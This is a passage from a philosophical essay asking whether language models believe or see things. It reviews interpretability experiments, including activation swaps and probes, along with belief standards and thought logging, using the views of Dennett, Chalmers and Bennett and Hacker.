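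The swap might also have worked because the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6", so that the researchers were changing the answer directly. To test this, they compared swapping the unspoken step with swapping the answer at different depths in the network. Swapping the step took effect earlier, typically by about 17 per cent, as it should if the model first arrives at "spider" and then uses it to find the number of legs.

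In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, considered whether a model could skip the intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine something generally French with something about capital cities, and so reach Paris without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the difference in timing counts against this. He reports that he and his colleagues reproduced the main findings in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But for some of the prompts he examined in that model, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. The two-step account may therefore be right for only some questions.

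### Which contents does the evidence support?

A change from "8" to "6" is not enough to show that the direction stands for ants, since it might stand for insects or for having six legs. A further experiment by Gurnee and colleagues helps with this problem. They made the same swap of "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. If the direction had stood for Beijing, it is hard to see why the swap would also have produced the right continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps put the expected answer first, and 101 did so when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most of the failures came where the original word had scored weakly in the lens, so the evidence is much better for a content like "France" than for one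 like "seven".

These directions may be about animals and countries and not just about words, even though the researchers picked them out by their tendency to make the model say a word. An impulse to say "ant" would not by itself produce the answer "6". In another test, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens gave high scores to the English word "big", and replacing the direction for "big" with the one for "long" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". This suggests that the direction has some content that the two languages share. Nanda is more cautious, because the directions for a word and its translation may simply be close together. Whether a state that plays such a role in a system trained mostly on text can really be about ants depends on one's theory of content.

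The study also contains an unusually clear case of information that is present in a model but not used in some tasks. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into a Spanish passage. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so anyone relying on the lens alone would have concluded that the model was using the same representation each time.

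The model must have some information about the passage's language to continue in Spanish, so other activations presumably carry it. When we ask whether the model represents the passage as Spanish, we therefore have to say which activations we mean and what the model uses them to do.

Ordinary probes can mislead in a similar way. For ninety two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the step and subtracted the average for all the steps. They then split each direction into a part that the lens could account for and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the lens part was held at its original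 value. Most of what such a probe detects therefore seems to contribute very little to answering these questions.

These results are less vulnerable to the triviality problem than many others. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the lens from a general collection of text before they chose the questions, and did not train it to make the swaps succeed. The swaps could have failed, and they did when the task was to continue a Spanish passage. Still, Nanda calls the lens a crude approximation, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. It has entries only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words.

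The study's title makes the bolder claim that the directions the lens finds work like the *global workspace* that Dehaene and Naccache helped to describe in the human brain. A global workspace makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and colleagues discuss several differences, including that these models lack the self-sustaining activity they think maintains the workspace in people. The evidence about spiders and ants doesn't depend on whether the comparison holds.

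This evidence supports the claim that certain activations in these models represent spiders, France or the Spanish language in the sense of Harding's first two conditions, and the swaps produce something like the errors that the third requires. An error that nobody had induced would be better evidence for the third condition, such as a model answering "6" to the original question after "ant" had scored highly in the middle layers. But "spider" alone can't be true or false. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a lens reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combines the three. The same words might appear for one spider with eight legs or for the legs of eight spiders. The woman believes a whole proposition, that the number 12 is coming, and a list of its words would not distinguish her belief from a hope that the number 12 is coming, or from a belief that it isn't.

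## Do "sees" and "believes" apply to a whole AI model?

When a monkey reports that the dots moved up, we say the monkey saw them move, not that its MT neurons did. When a language model answers "8" because some of its activations represent a spider, we can likewise ask whether the model as a whole believes that spiders have eight legs. Some philosophers would decide this by looking only at what the model does, while others would also look at what goes on inside it.

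### Two ways to qualify as a believer

Dennett took the first approach. To adopt the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess player who attacks a computer's queen expects it to move the queen to safety, even if she knows nothing about its circuits or program. Dennett held that to have beliefs is just to behave in ways that this strategy reliably predicts.

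Dennett used the example of a lectern to address the worry that the strategy works for anything. We could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still is the best way to do so, but he answered that this gives us no predictions that we didn't already have.

Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) argues that beliefs are real patterns in what people do, not useful fictions. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which a grid of cells changes by a simple rule about how many of each cell's neighbours are on. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can often predict what will happen without applying the rule to every cell, although her prediction will be wrong if a glider hits something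 she overlooked.

Ned Block had raised a difficulty for this approach in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and replies to each remark by looking up a suitable continuation. We could predict its replies by treating it as intelligent, but it seems to have no more intelligence than a jukebox. The example is less worrying in practice because no such machine could exist, as it would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. It still suggests that how a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it has beliefs.

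On the second approach, a believer needs inner states with the right content and role. Lewis's definition of belief by its causes and effects is one version. Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two approaches in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to look for whole attitudes inside AI systems, not just concepts, a project he calls propositional interpretability. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, it may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Knowing the complete proposition still leaves open whether the system takes it to be true, aims to make it true, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

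He sets the goal of *thought logging*, in which a second program would list a system's attitudes as they change. While the system played chess, for example, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

Existing methods do only part of this. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It also began to advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if it had acquired a false belief. But it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably complete both sentences correctly by that belief. In 2024 Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt studied how a model combines concepts. They used one probe to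 find names, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name went with which country, and so could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Their method applies to small invented worlds, and it doesn't distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from wanting him to.

Chalmers considers the objection that AI systems can't have beliefs because they lack consciousness, understanding or a mind. He replies that we can define *generalised* attitudes that require none of these. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. He also thinks there are several notions close to belief, so disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal. Research can continue with generalised attitudes, and they may be enough for an engineer who wants to know a system's goals. But someone who asks whether a model believes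 that the number 12 is coming wants to know more than whether it has beliefs in the sense that a thermostat does.

Another objection is that we could in principle predict everything a model does from its weights and inputs, without mentioning attitudes. Chalmers accepts this, but says that such predictions would not explain why the model acted as it did and would miss generalisations. That seems right, since two chess programs with very different code will both rescue a threatened queen, and a list of their calculations would not show what they have in common.

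Models also give inconsistent answers. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however we ask, but no stable belief if its answer changes with the wording. People can be inconsistent too. A man may say he trusts his brother but never lend him money, and there may be no simple answer to whether he trusts him.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what an inner state would have to be like to count as a belief. They are looking for some way in which a model marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark in deciding what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

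| Standard | What it requires | How a state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on matters the model ought to know about | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | The marks fit together, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its mark | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | We can read the marks in the same way on every subject | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
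| Use | The marks help to determine what the model does | Changing a mark makes no difference to the output |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we want to explain a model's successes by what it gets right. They compare this requirement with Davidson's principle that we can interpret people only if we find them largely right.

Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of why accuracy is not enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. But the sentences they used contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original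 sentences.

Coherence alone is also too weak a standard. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a state could be coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe, or what is true and easy to check online. Testing the state on false sentences that many people believe, such as "Bats are blind", could rule out some of these alternatives. It is harder to rule out that the state tracks what scientists accept, because researchers need test sentences whose truth is already settled.

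Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' claim that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. They say this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and keeping track of the truth often helped them do that. Similarly, keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text. The argument is sound, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

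Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to several models. The large ones separated truths from falsehoods well, and steering their activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied subjects found directions that worked across those subjects. Coherence was only moderate, as it is in people's beliefs. This isn't a decisive failure, but coherence is the standard that most directly tests whether a state is about a fact or a form of words.

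### Sixteen questions and one degree of belief

As the umbrella case showed, it is hard to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour because what they do also depends on what they want. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reduce this problem by telling a model what is at stake. They then test whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts its answers.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the model received sixteen separate questions. Three asked for a probability in different ways, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some decisions were bets. For example, if a model gains two points when an event occurs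 and loses one when it doesn't, it should accept the bet when it thinks the event's probability is above a third.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to this:

odds of "yes" = *k* × (*z* / (1 − *z*))^*β*

They estimated *k* and *β* for each question and required *β* to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always made "yes" more likely. For example, if *k* is 4 and *β* is 2, a model with a *z* of 0.5 will say "yes" 80 per cent of the time. It will say "yes" half the time if *z* is a third, and 20 per cent of the time if *z* is 0.2.

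To test the assumption, they inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured how often the prediction put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers together. Presentation also affected the weaker models more. They often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet.

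These results are good evidence that capable models meet Dennett's condition, at least for decisions like these. Smolin and Wilder stress that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator could also pass the test if someone added a rule for each decision, because it would derive all sixteen answers from one probability. Nobody wrote such rules for the model. The test also concerns sixteen questions about the same event, whereas what the woman at the bus stop believes about the 12 affects what she does about her brother's lunch, her appointment and much else. Dennett could say that the calculator has a very thin kind of belief, the model a richer one, and the woman a richer one still.

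### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

The standard of use is harder to satisfy when a model has to act. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the language model gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small text grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded 200 attempts, totalling 3,194 moves, and used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and whether it took itself to have the key and the door to be open. They inferred how much the model valued each situation from the moves it chose.

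The *belief-action gap* is the difference in expected value between the best move, given what the model seems to believe, and the move it makes. If *q*(*s*) is the probability that the decoded belief gives to situation *s*, *V*(*s*, *a*) is the value of making move *a* there, and *a*\* is the move the model makes, then:

gap = max over *a* of Σ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *a*\*)

Suppose the decoded belief is a 0.7 probability that the model is in one cell and a 0.3 probability that it is in another. Moving up is worth 10 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 4 from either. The expected value is 7 for moving up and 4 for moving right, so a model that moves right has a gap of 3.

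The researchers compared the move the model made when forced to answer at once with the move it made after reasoning in words. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the decoded beliefs about the model's location became less precise. For positions that were not in their training data, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards.

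There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. First, a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. In the example, if the two cells were equally probable, moving up would be worth 5 and the gap would be 1. Second, the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. Before the model reasoned, they correctly predicted its direction, out of four, 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Part of the gap may therefore reflect mistakes about what the model values.

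Other results don't depend on these estimates. At intermediate points in the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues asked the model factual questions about the grid and also made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any answer about its current situation going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three other cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction. When the researchers inserted a claim that its second choice was correct, it usually switched to that choice, even though the claim contained no new information about the grid.

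In this study, looking inside the model reveals information about its situation that seems to have too little influence on what it does. If we look only at its behaviour, crediting the model with the belief that there is a wall ahead does not predict that it will walk into the wall. But people also act against what they know. A man who knows that the library is closed on Mondays may walk there on a Monday out of habit, and we still say he knew it was closed, because his knowledge usually guides him. So a few walks into walls don't show that the model lacks beliefs, but a model whose moves regularly contradicted its answers would be a poor candidate for having them.

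### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed such sentences in 1942, thought that asserting something implies that one believes it. The first half of the sentence therefore implies the belief that the second half denies. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve language models grasp this connection.

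They made sentences of this form from 200 ordinary propositions, such as that the side gate is closed, and asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying them. The models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Their judgments also depended on what Robin was doing. If she was only reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, she could add, without absurdity, that she didn't believe it. When the models reasoned before answering, this change raised their acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

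The researchers then asked the models to judge what Robin would say in various situations, and separately what situation she was probably in when she said something. The two sets of judgements often didn't match. Most models judged that Robin would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it" if she had read the inspection report and was still convinced that the skywalk was unsafe. Yet when given the sentence, they often judged that she was probably in that situation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models apply a remembered rule about such sentences instead of reasoning about the speaker. In support of this conclusion, some models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning about the sentences. It would help to know whether people's judgements match better.

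The study tests whether the models understand what someone else's assertion indicates about her beliefs, not whether they have beliefs themselves. A system could do well on this test without having any. The study still has limited relevance to both approaches, because researchers who ask a model what it believes rely on its understanding of the word "believe".

### Human answers without human mechanisms

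A model may give the same answers as people but produce them quite differently, just as an aeroplane flies without a bird's muscles. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *ascription fallacy* for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance, and then using a theory of human cognition to explain the system's output.

Da Pelo and colleagues use the example of Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. It predicts people's choices in such experiments very well, and its makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model trained to match people's choices will naturally match them, and that many different mechanisms could produce the match. They report that other language models, given only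 a description of how one standard task works, came close to Centaur's performance on it.

This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as an explanation of how people think, but a weaker objection to ascribing beliefs. On Dennett's view, saying that a system believes something makes no claim about its mechanism, and Lewis's definition allows the mechanism to vary. The objection applies only if we infer from a model's answers alone that it has the inner organisation that belief requires. To show that it has this organisation, we need the kind of evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's standards require.

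### Filing cabinets and slide rules

Bennett and Hacker think that no evidence of this kind could help. They think it is a mistake to apply psychological words literally to computers, though not a mereological fallacy. They say that we store information in a computer as we do in a filing cabinet, and a filing cabinet remembers nothing. We can also get the result of a calculation from a slide rule, although neither the slide rule nor anyone else has calculated it. In their view, to calculate literally, one has to grasp concepts, know and follow rules, and understand what one is doing, which they say computers "do not and cannot" do.

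The best reply uses their own account of when such words apply. They allowed that the child who calls her father a doctor half-believes that he is one, because she meets some of the criteria for believing it. A slide rule meets none of the criteria, but a language model can say that the 12 goes to the hospital, answer questions about the route, correct someone who gets it wrong and, if it has access to a booking system, book a ticket. If they object that the model does not understand the words, we can reply that the evidence that the child understands them seems to be more behaviour of the same kind.

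Bennett and Hacker could answer that the child's words belong to a life in which she also looks for things, wants them and is surprised not to find them. A model that only produces text does little of this, which is a good reason to hesitate. But that reason depends on what a particular system does, so it would be weaker for a model that controlled a robot, and it doesn't support the claim that computers *cannot* believe anything.

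### Who or what would the believer be?

It is harder to say whose beliefs we are discussing with a language model than with a person, because there are several candidates. Thousands of people may be using the same set of weights at once in separate conversations, and one conversation may run on several machines. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the model, the physical instance (the hardware running it at a given time) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation).

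Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how far beliefs vary between instances. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. They collected 750 answers from each model in each domain. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well than they predicted other answers given after the same piece.

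Instances of a model can reach different conclusions at the same time, unlike a single believer who changes her mind from one day to the next. If one instance concludes that a certain player is the werewolf while another concludes that he is not, and neither has access to the other, we would have to say that the model believes both. It is more natural to ascribe each judgement to an instance. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would hold its standing beliefs, including those not currently active, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, while its activations would hold current judgements. The instances could then share most of their beliefs and differ in what they have just worked out.

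Another candidate for having beliefs is the character that a model presents. Suppose a user asks a model to play an astronomer of the year 1500. The astronomer says that the sun goes round the earth, and keeps saying so if the user argues. On Dennett's approach, we can predict these replies by ascribing the belief to the astronomer. But to predict that the model will say the opposite when the user ends the game, we need to ascribe a different belief to whatever is playing the part. Examining the model's internal states might help to separate the two. If the state that marks sentences as true or false marked "The sun goes round the earth" as false throughout, the instance would be like an actor playing the astronomer.

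This may not be true of every character. A model's usual helpful manner also comes from training, and there may be no other character underneath it. *Where is the Mind?* cites research on *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that shape how it tends to behave. It argues that we should take seriously two further candidates, a persona within a single instance and a persona of the model as a whole. There would be little reason to count personas as believers if changing the persona changed only the model's tone, but the case would be much stronger if it also changed which sentences the model marked as true and acted on.

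### What would it take for a model to see?

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. A model that receives a photograph of the bus may reply that the number 12 is coming, but it could have got this answer from the question, or from what buses on that road usually look like. To find out, we could ask "What number is on the bus?" with the photograph, then with a copy in which someone has changed the 12 to a 21, and then with a plain grey rectangle:

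| Original photograph | Altered photograph | Grey rectangle | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | "21" | "I can't tell" | The answer depends on the number in the picture |
| "12" | "21" | "12" | The model uses the number if there is one, and otherwise guesses |
| "12" | "12" | "12" | The model is relying on what it expects |

The altered photograph is important because a model tested on only the first and third pictures could pass by noticing that there was a bus and guessing its number.

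Chalmers also discusses evidence from inside a model. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responded both to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. So a picture can put a model into a state that the model also uses when it talks about the thing pictured. But pictures of other bridges could activate the direction too, so its activation alone doesn't show that the model recognised the Golden Gate Bridge.

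Such a model can fairly easily meet several of the conditions philosophers have proposed for seeing. Grice required the object to cause the viewer's impression, and a bus in front of a live camera can cause a model's answer. "See" is a success verb, so there must also be a bus, which depends on the model's surroundings. If the picture is last week's photograph, we could say at most that the model sees a bus *in the photograph*, as we would of a person. Lewis required different scenes to produce different experiences that match them. We can test whether a model's answers match a wide range of scenes, and it could tell scenes apart well enough to meet the discrimination part of his condition.

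It is much less clear whether the model has any visual experience that matches the scene. If models have beliefs about what is in front of a camera, they may also have states with the content that Lewis required, but those states need not be experiences. Even with people, we hesitate to say "sees" when there is no experience. For example, some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point accurately to a light while insisting that they see nothing. Chalmers thinks we might extend thought logging to perception, perhaps by describing the contents mathematically. But he thinks that logging consciousness would first require a theory of how physical or computational states give rise to it.

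Bennett and Hacker would also ask what the model does with its visual input, since in their words "the perceiver is also the actor". A model that receives one photograph can't move closer to see better, but one that controls the camera could turn it towards the road and zoom in when the number was too blurred to read. Someone who thinks that seeing is a way of finding things out would then have little reason to deny that this second model sees. For someone who thinks that seeing requires experience, the model's control of the camera wouldn't be evidence either way.
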